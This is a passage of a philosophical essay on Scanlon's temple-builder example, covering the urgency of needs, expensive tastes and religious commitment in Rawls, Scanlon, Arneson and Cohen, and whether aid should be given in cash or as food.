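w = u(x, y).

Here w is a person's overall well-being, x lists her circumstances, including her goods, rights and opportunities, and y lists everything about her that affects her satisfaction, including her abilities, aims and desires. Rawls replaces this with

g = f(x, p),

where g is an index of primary goods, x now lists the primary goods she holds, and p describes only the features that all citizens share as free and equal persons. Suppose the builder and his neighbour have the same income, liberties and opportunities. Their values of w may differ greatly, because the builder is miserable without his monument. Their values of g are the same, and they would stay the same if he became twice as devoted, because p doesn't include his devotion.

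Rawls compares this with religious toleration, which gives no weight to how strongly people object to others' beliefs. The rule that denies the builder extra stone also protects him from neighbours who passionately want to stop his worship.

In a footnote, Rawls says he believes his revised account of primary goods agrees with "Preference and Urgency". He also says that his account isn't naturalistic, because it depends on a conception of the person. That conception is a moral ideal, so someone who rejects it need not accept the list of primary goods. But the ideal includes nothing about food or monuments, and we can use it together with facts about what citizens need to work out which goods matter. This is less circular than saying that food is urgent because it gives a strong claim to help.

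But the account is hard to extend to strangers in general. Rawls describes what members of a society may claim from its institutions. A shipwrecked foreigner who will never join that society still has an urgent claim to food, and his need doesn't seem to depend on anyone regarding him as a fellow citizen.

### Reasons for rejecting a principle

Scanlon's later moral theory, *contractualism*, covers strangers as well as fellow citizens. It holds that an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Scanlon and Foisneau's *The path to What We Owe to Each Other* (2020), an interview about Scanlon's career, describes how he came to think in the 1990s that desires never provide reasons by themselves. A thirsty person's reason to drink is that water would relieve her thirst, and her desire consists partly in seeing that fact as a reason. Desires can be mistaken.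 On this view, the strength of the builder's desire may show how strong a reason he thinks he has, but it doesn't make the reason strong.

Scanlon, in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), judges principles by individuals' reasons for accepting or rejecting them rather than by amounts of utility. A person's reason for rejecting a principle has to be sufficient in light of other people's reasons for wanting it. Suppose one principle requires strangers to help whoever has the strongest preference, and another requires them to help hungry people first. The hungry neighbour can object to the first principle because the neighbour could fall ill or die whenever someone nearby wanted stone badly enough. The builder can object to the second because he may never finish his monument, but he can keep building, and he would get the same priority if he went hungry.

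Scanlon emphasises that people have reason to want security as well as particular benefits. Under the first principle, nobody could count on being fed, because someone with a passionate project might always take priority. The builder also has reason to want the assurance that he would be fed, even if he never has to rely on it.

The builder may say that his reason is stronger than all of these because his god deserves the monument. In the interview, Scanlon says he counts only "personal" reasons, which concern how a principle would affect someone's own life. The builder can complain that his life would lack its central project, but he can't reject the principle on his god's behalf. Strangers can therefore set his theology aside without declaring it false, although a believer may well think the restriction assumes too much.

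The 2025 paper also suggests a reply to Wisniewski's dissenter. The philosopher Gerald Gaus holds that each person must have sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer a moral principle to having no principle on the matter. Scanlon points out that this would let one person who thought the hungry undeserving block a requirement to feed them. He asks about respect for the hungry, whose need this person dismisses. On Scanlon's view, the dissenter's reasons have to be weighed against those of the hungry.

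A critic could say that calling the neighbour's reason stronger is just another way of calling food more urgent. Scanlon considers a similar complaint about promises, that he is only restating what people already think, and replies that he explains what they think in terms of reasons. That reply has some force here, because we can say that hunger hurts people, weakens them and eventually kills them without mentioning claims to help. But Scanlon doesn't derive the comparison between such reasons from anything deeper. He calls claims about reasons "the bedrock (or perhaps I should say the shifting sand)" on which we have to stand.

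He doesn't offer a formula for the comparison either. He thinks we can't specify in the abstract how serious someone's need must be to justify breaking a promise, and he allows that some questions about reasons may have no determinate answer. A starving neighbour clearly comes before the monument, but it is less clear whom strangers should help if the neighbour faces only a fortnight of dull meals and the builder is about to lose his life's work.

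## Religious commitment, choice and the form help should take

The builder differs from his hungry neighbour in that his aim is religious, he may have chosen it, and few people share it. Each difference might seem to explain why strangers owe him less, so it helps to change them one at a time.

The temple builder's claim to help would be no stronger if he wanted a statue of a footballer instead of a monument to his god, so religion isn't what makes it weak. Even if he grew up in his faith and never chose it, it seems that strangers should feed the neighbour first. A monument wouldn't become as urgent as a meal if everyone in town wanted one, just as a drug doesn't become less urgent because only one person in a million needs it.

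None of these features explains the verdict by itself, but choice and rarity may still affect what people can claim. Egalitarians, who think justice requires some kind of equality, have mostly debated this by discussing *expensive tastes*, which are preferences that cost more than average to satisfy. Someone with an expensive taste gets less satisfaction from the same resources. If the builder and his neighbour each have £100 a week and only the builder is miserable, it seems that someone who wants to equalise welfare must take money from the neighbour and give it to the builder.

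### Compensation for a demanding faith

Scanlon raised a religious version of this problem in 1986. A person's religion is partly an accident of upbringing, and some religions are much harder to live by than others. A standard of equal welfare would therefore require compensating people whose religion is onerous, fills them with guilt or doesn't suit their strengths and weaknesses. Scanlon finds this "distinctly odd". Compensation might destroy the point of a religious burden, as paying someone to keep a fast could stop it from being a sacrifice. But his main reason is that a believer who asked for compensation would have to treat his faith as bad luck, when he holds it because he thinks it is right.

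Arneson replied in 1989 by separating what equality favours from what we should do all things considered. A scheme to compensate people for their upbringing would hurt innocent parents far more than it would advance equality, so we could reject it and still think equality counts in its favour. He imagines someone who grows up among the Amish, loses his faith and moves to the city, where he has no idea how to satisfy ordinary secular wants. Arneson thinks equality may require giving him more than sophisticated city dwellers get, although he doesn't propose that any government do so.

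This doesn't quite meet the objection, because the objection doesn't depend on side effects. Even if the parents were dead and the money cost nobody anything, it would be strange for a believer to ask for compensation for having learned what he takes to be the truth. The man who left the Amish can ask for it because he no longer believes, and Arneson accepts that the man would have no such claim if his values hadn't changed.

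Another of his examples is more effective. A government subsidises two poor tribes that differ only in their rituals. One uses a psychedelic made from the peyote cactus, and the other an alcoholic drink made from a different cactus. Say each household gets £100 and spends £10 on the ritual. If the price of peyote then rises so that the ritual costs £40, the households that use it have £60 left for everything else, while the others still have £90. The peyote users could ask for a larger subsidy without doubting their religion. The builder could likewise stand by his god and complain about the price of stone. But the government already owes both tribes support because they are badly off. The example shows that a person can affirm a commitment and still have a claim to help with its cost, but it doesn't show how strong that claim is.

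Arneson's ideal is *equal opportunity for welfare*. People have it when their options are equally good, given how well each person can understand and act on them. Suppose two eighteen-year-olds can each train as a nurse, with an expected welfare of 70, or try to make a living from music, with an expected welfare of 50. If one picks nursing and the other picks music, their prospects will be unequal, but the musician has no complaint, because people should answer for the foreseeable results of their voluntary choices. If someone converts to a demanding religion and his prospects fall, Arneson suggests that we may treat the conversion as a voluntary choice or as a failure of prudence, and hold the convert responsible either way.

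"Failure of prudence" is an odd description of a conversion. A convert who believes he has found the truth hasn't miscalculated his own welfare, because he wasn't trying to calculate it. The reply also doesn't apply to a builder who grew up in his faith.

In a 1995 postscript, Arneson admitted a further problem, using an example from the philosopher Brian Barry. Nurses in a very unequal society secretly swap newborn babies at random, so that every baby has the same chance of going home to a rich family. Arneson thinks this society would still be far from just. Similarly, if the nurses shuffled babies among religious families, each baby would have the same chance of an easy faith, but this would do little for the one who grew up believing he owed his god a monument. Arneson also describes a stricter version of the ideal, which requires that people who behave as prudently as we could reasonably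 expect actually end up equally well off. A builder raised in a costly faith may then have a claim to compensation after all.

### Chosen tastes and unusual tastes

Scanlon had already doubted in 1975 that choice is what matters. He considered the suggestion that expensive preferences give people weak claims because people can cultivate them. If that were the whole explanation, he argued, we would care how a preference actually arose. But he thought strangers would have the same reason to help with an activity whether a person decided to take it up or drifted into it through chance encounters. He thought the relevant fact was that an interest of this kind *could* arise from choice. Since a person might never have had it, it is of peripheral importance from an objective point of view, however much it matters to that person.

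In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, G. A. Cohen (1989) disagrees. He imagines two people with the same expensive interest, which neither can now get rid of. One chose to develop it, knowing what it would cost. The other acquired it unknowingly, or developed it before an unforeseeable rise in its price. Cohen thinks we should favour the second person more. We might help the first out of charity, but it is harder to say that justice requires it. More broadly, he thinks egalitarians should correct for luck and not for choice. He treats this as a matter of degree, since choices can be more or less genuine, so he thinks a person has less cause for complaint the more he knew when he chose.

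Cohen seems right about this pair, but because both want the same thing, the example doesn't explain why food comes before stone. A man who gambled away his food money chose the risk, yet he still seems to have a stronger claim to a meal than a builder who never chose his faith has to stone.

Cohen also questions whether an interest that a person might never have had must lack urgency. Religion looks like a counterexample, because some people have none and yet claims to religious freedom are urgent. Scanlon replied by asking whether we would think them urgent if we didn't believe that "religion or something like it has a central place in anyone's life". Cohen asks how this "something" resembles religion. It can't just be that it matters as much to the person, because urgency would then depend on strength of preference again, and he finds nothing in every normal life that resembles religion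 in any other relevant way. Scanlon could answer that people share a general interest in pursuing their convictions, which supports freedom of worship much better than it supports a claim to be supplied with stone.

#### How Cohen amends his view

The example of religious guilt leads Cohen to change his position. He had held that people have a case for compensation for any loss of welfare they didn't choose, except the loss of offensive pleasures such as those of dominating others. People often don't choose their religion, and a convinced believer can't decide to drop his faith any more than he can decide to stop believing that the earth is round. So it seems that others should compensate him for his guilt. Cohen is tempted to accept this in some cases. If someone suffers because of a plainly false belief that God commands him to suffer, perhaps others should give him priority for scarce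 recreational facilities, even though he would never ask for it.

He then amends the principle to compensate people for disadvantages that they didn't choose and *would choose not to suffer from*. The guilty believer thinks he ought to feel guilty, so he wouldn't choose to be free of the feeling, and the amended principle gives him no claim.

The builder would usually be glad to be rid of the cost of his monument. Cohen compares the believer with someone who loves the music of Alban Berg, which costs more to hear than be-bop. She wouldn't give up her taste, but she would gladly give up the expense, because it is no part of what makes Berg good. Cohen also finds nothing strange in a lame or poor person asking for the cost of travelling on a pilgrimage. He therefore sees nothing glaringly odd in a believer claiming public money because his worship happens to be expensive. The believer would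 lose this claim if his god demanded the monument *because* it was expensive, since he wouldn't then want anyone to remove the cost.

Cohen can say all this and still accept Scanlon's verdict. He agrees that we need an objective way to compare the size of people's advantages, and he reads Scanlon charitably as saying only that the monument is less urgent than a decent diet. They disagree about whether justice also gives the builder a substantial claim to stone. Scanlon allows only that "perhaps" the builder has some claim.

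According to Knight, in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, Cohen later came to think that even chosen expensive tastes can call for compensation if they rest on a judgment about what is valuable, because it is unreasonable to expect people not to develop such tastes. The builder's devotion surely rests on such a judgment. Someone who deliberately acquired a liking for a more expensive brand of crisps, without thinking it any better, would have a much weaker claim to compensation.

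It isn't clear how many people choose expensive tastes. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, points out that such a choice looks irrational on its face, and asks whether the worry about it is warranted. A person who only wants satisfaction will get more of it for the same money from cheap tastes. If the builder chose his monument, he didn't do so to get satisfaction.

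### Arneson's change of view

In 1989 Arneson still measured welfare by the satisfaction of a person's informed, self-interested preferences. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) dates his change of mind to the late 1990s and traces it to several problems. People who live under severe oppression may learn to want very little, and if the damage is permanent, even full information and calm reflection won't restore their ambitions. People can also be wrong about their own good, like Rawls's gifted man whose only wish is to count blades of grass. And some desires, like the wish in Parfit's example that a stranger recover, aren't for one's own good, but it is hard to separate them from self-interested ones without already knowing what welfare is.

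In the 1995 postscript, Arneson already calls the conception of welfare in his 1989 paper "objectivist", but only in the sense that a person's actual beliefs, desires and values don't settle how well off she is. A view based on ideal preferences can be objectivist in that sense. He eventually went further and adopted an *objective list theory*, on which certain things make a person's life better whatever she thinks of them. In his example, Samantha writes an excellent poem but dismisses it because she has accepted a silly theory of art. Arneson thinks the poem improves her life anyway.

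This change need not lower the value of the monument. Arneson allows that the list could include success in a person's important aims, with the person herself deciding which are important, so his new theory could still rank the monument above better meals.

The theory also makes it easier to justify overriding people's choices for their own good. Arneson accepts that this can be right in principle, but he wants governments to hold back in practice, partly because autonomy is valuable in itself and partly because states are limited in what they can do well.

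### Money, food and stone

*In-kind aid* is help given as particular goods or services, such as food or housing, instead of money. Bruenig wrote his 2013 post after the writer Mike Konczal brought Scanlon's passage into an online argument about whether to give people cash or in-kind benefits. The passage has a clear appeal for defenders of in-kind aid, because if strangers owe the builder food and not stone, perhaps the state should hand out food instead of cash.

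Bruenig replies that a cash transfer is income, not aid, and belongs to the recipient just as a wage does. He thinks people miss this because they treat pre-tax earnings as what really belongs to each person and benefits as a gift out of somebody else's share. If society has good reasons to stop people from buying something, as it does with drugs, it should ban the purchase for everyone. If a poor man wastes his benefits by spending them on a monument, a rich man who spends his wages on one wastes them too. Bruenig makes an exception for people who are mentally unfit to manage their spending.

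This is a strong objection to policing how people on benefits spend their money, but a weaker one to Scanlon, who never says what the builder may buy. The argument conflates what gives a person a claim, how large the claim is, and what he may do with what he receives. Suppose a man breaks his leg at work because his employer was careless. The injury gives him a claim to compensation, and his medical bills and lost wages put it at £4,000. He can spend the money on a holiday, but that doesn't mean his employer owed him a holiday.

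In the same way, the builder's poverty may give him a claim to support, and the price of a decent diet may help determine how much he should get. Scanlon can hold that the builder's devotion adds little or nothing to that amount, while Bruenig holds that the builder is free to spend it all on stone for his temple. Calling the transfer income doesn't explain why the builder should have it or how large it should be, though his need for food might explain both.

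Giving him food may still help fund the temple. Suppose he has £100 a week and spends £50 on rent, £30 on bread and lentils and £20 on stone. A decent diet would cost £60. Suppose also that he would spend any extra money on stone and can't sell food.

| Weekly help | Value of food eaten | Rent | Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £30 | £50 | £20 |
| Food worth £30 | £30 | £50 | £50 |
| £30 in cash | £30 | £50 | £50 |
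| Food worth £60 | £60 | £50 | £50 |
| £60 in cash | £30 | £50 | £80 |

A food parcel worth £30 has the same effect as £30 in cash, because the temple builder stops buying food and spends that £30 on stone instead. A parcel worth £60 improves his diet, but it also frees £30 for extra stone. If he could sell half of it for £20, he would go back to eating £30 worth of food and have £70 for stone.

So the form of the help matters only if the parcel contains more food than he would buy with cash. To keep their help from paying for any stone, his neighbours would have to control how he spends his own wages, and nothing in Scanlon's passage supports that. They may still prefer to give the larger parcel, since he eats badly, which is why they are helping, and £60 in cash wouldn't change that. They have a better reason if he has hungry children, who have their own claims to food and didn't choose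 his priorities. But most people who need food aren't like the builder. Someone who wants better meals can use £60 in cash to buy the ones they choose.

### Whose standard should policy use?

Anyone who prefers the parcel because it would do the builder more good needs some standard of what is good for him. Lewinsohn-Zamir argues that the law should use an objective one. Her list of goods contains autonomy and liberty, understanding, accomplishment, deep relationships and enjoyment. She treats people's preferences as evidence of what is good for them, rather than as what makes it good. One of her examples is Herman Melville's Bartleby, a clerk who says "I would prefer not to" whenever his employer asks him to do something, and who eventually prefers not to eat. He starves to death, so getting what he prefers does not improve his well-being.

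Unlike Bartleby, the builder can explain why he goes without food. His monument might even count as an accomplishment, if it is worthwhile. Lewinsohn-Zamir can still give food a special place, because people need adequate nutrition and health to run their own lives at all, although the builder already manages on bread and lentils.

She also separates judging a person's life from interfering with it. People should usually be free to act on mistaken ideas of their own good, but a state deciding how to use scarce resources may follow an objective standard, she argues, citing "Preference and Urgency". Officials often have little choice, since they don't know how strongly each citizen wants each thing. She finds such a standard already in property law. Bankruptcy rules protect some belongings from creditors, and the law may even stop owners from voluntarily giving up some kinds of property. Under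 rules like these, creditors might be able to take the builder's stone but not his bed, and he might be unable to sign away the bed's protection to get more stone.

The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius defend a very different standard in *Well-Being Policy* (2015). They argue that a government promoting well-being should not assume any theory of it, subjective or objective. In their view, respect for persons requires the government to promote what people themselves see as good for them, which might be pleasure for one person and excellence for another. It should go by people's values rather than their mere preferences, and only by the values they see as bearing on their own well-being.

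Such a policy should count the monument if the builder believes it would improve his own life, but not if he is building it purely for his god's sake.

The two views differ most clearly when he would rather have £60 in cash than the larger parcel. Lewinsohn-Zamir could say that the parcel is better for him, but it is awkward for officials to tell an adult that they are acting for his good when he has considered the matter and disagrees. They can avoid this by saying that they owe hungry people food, and leaving him to judge what else would make his life go well. A government could also give him the cash and let him apply his own standard, but it would still have to decide how much to give. If it based the amount on the price of a decent diet, it would be measuring his claim by an objective criterion.
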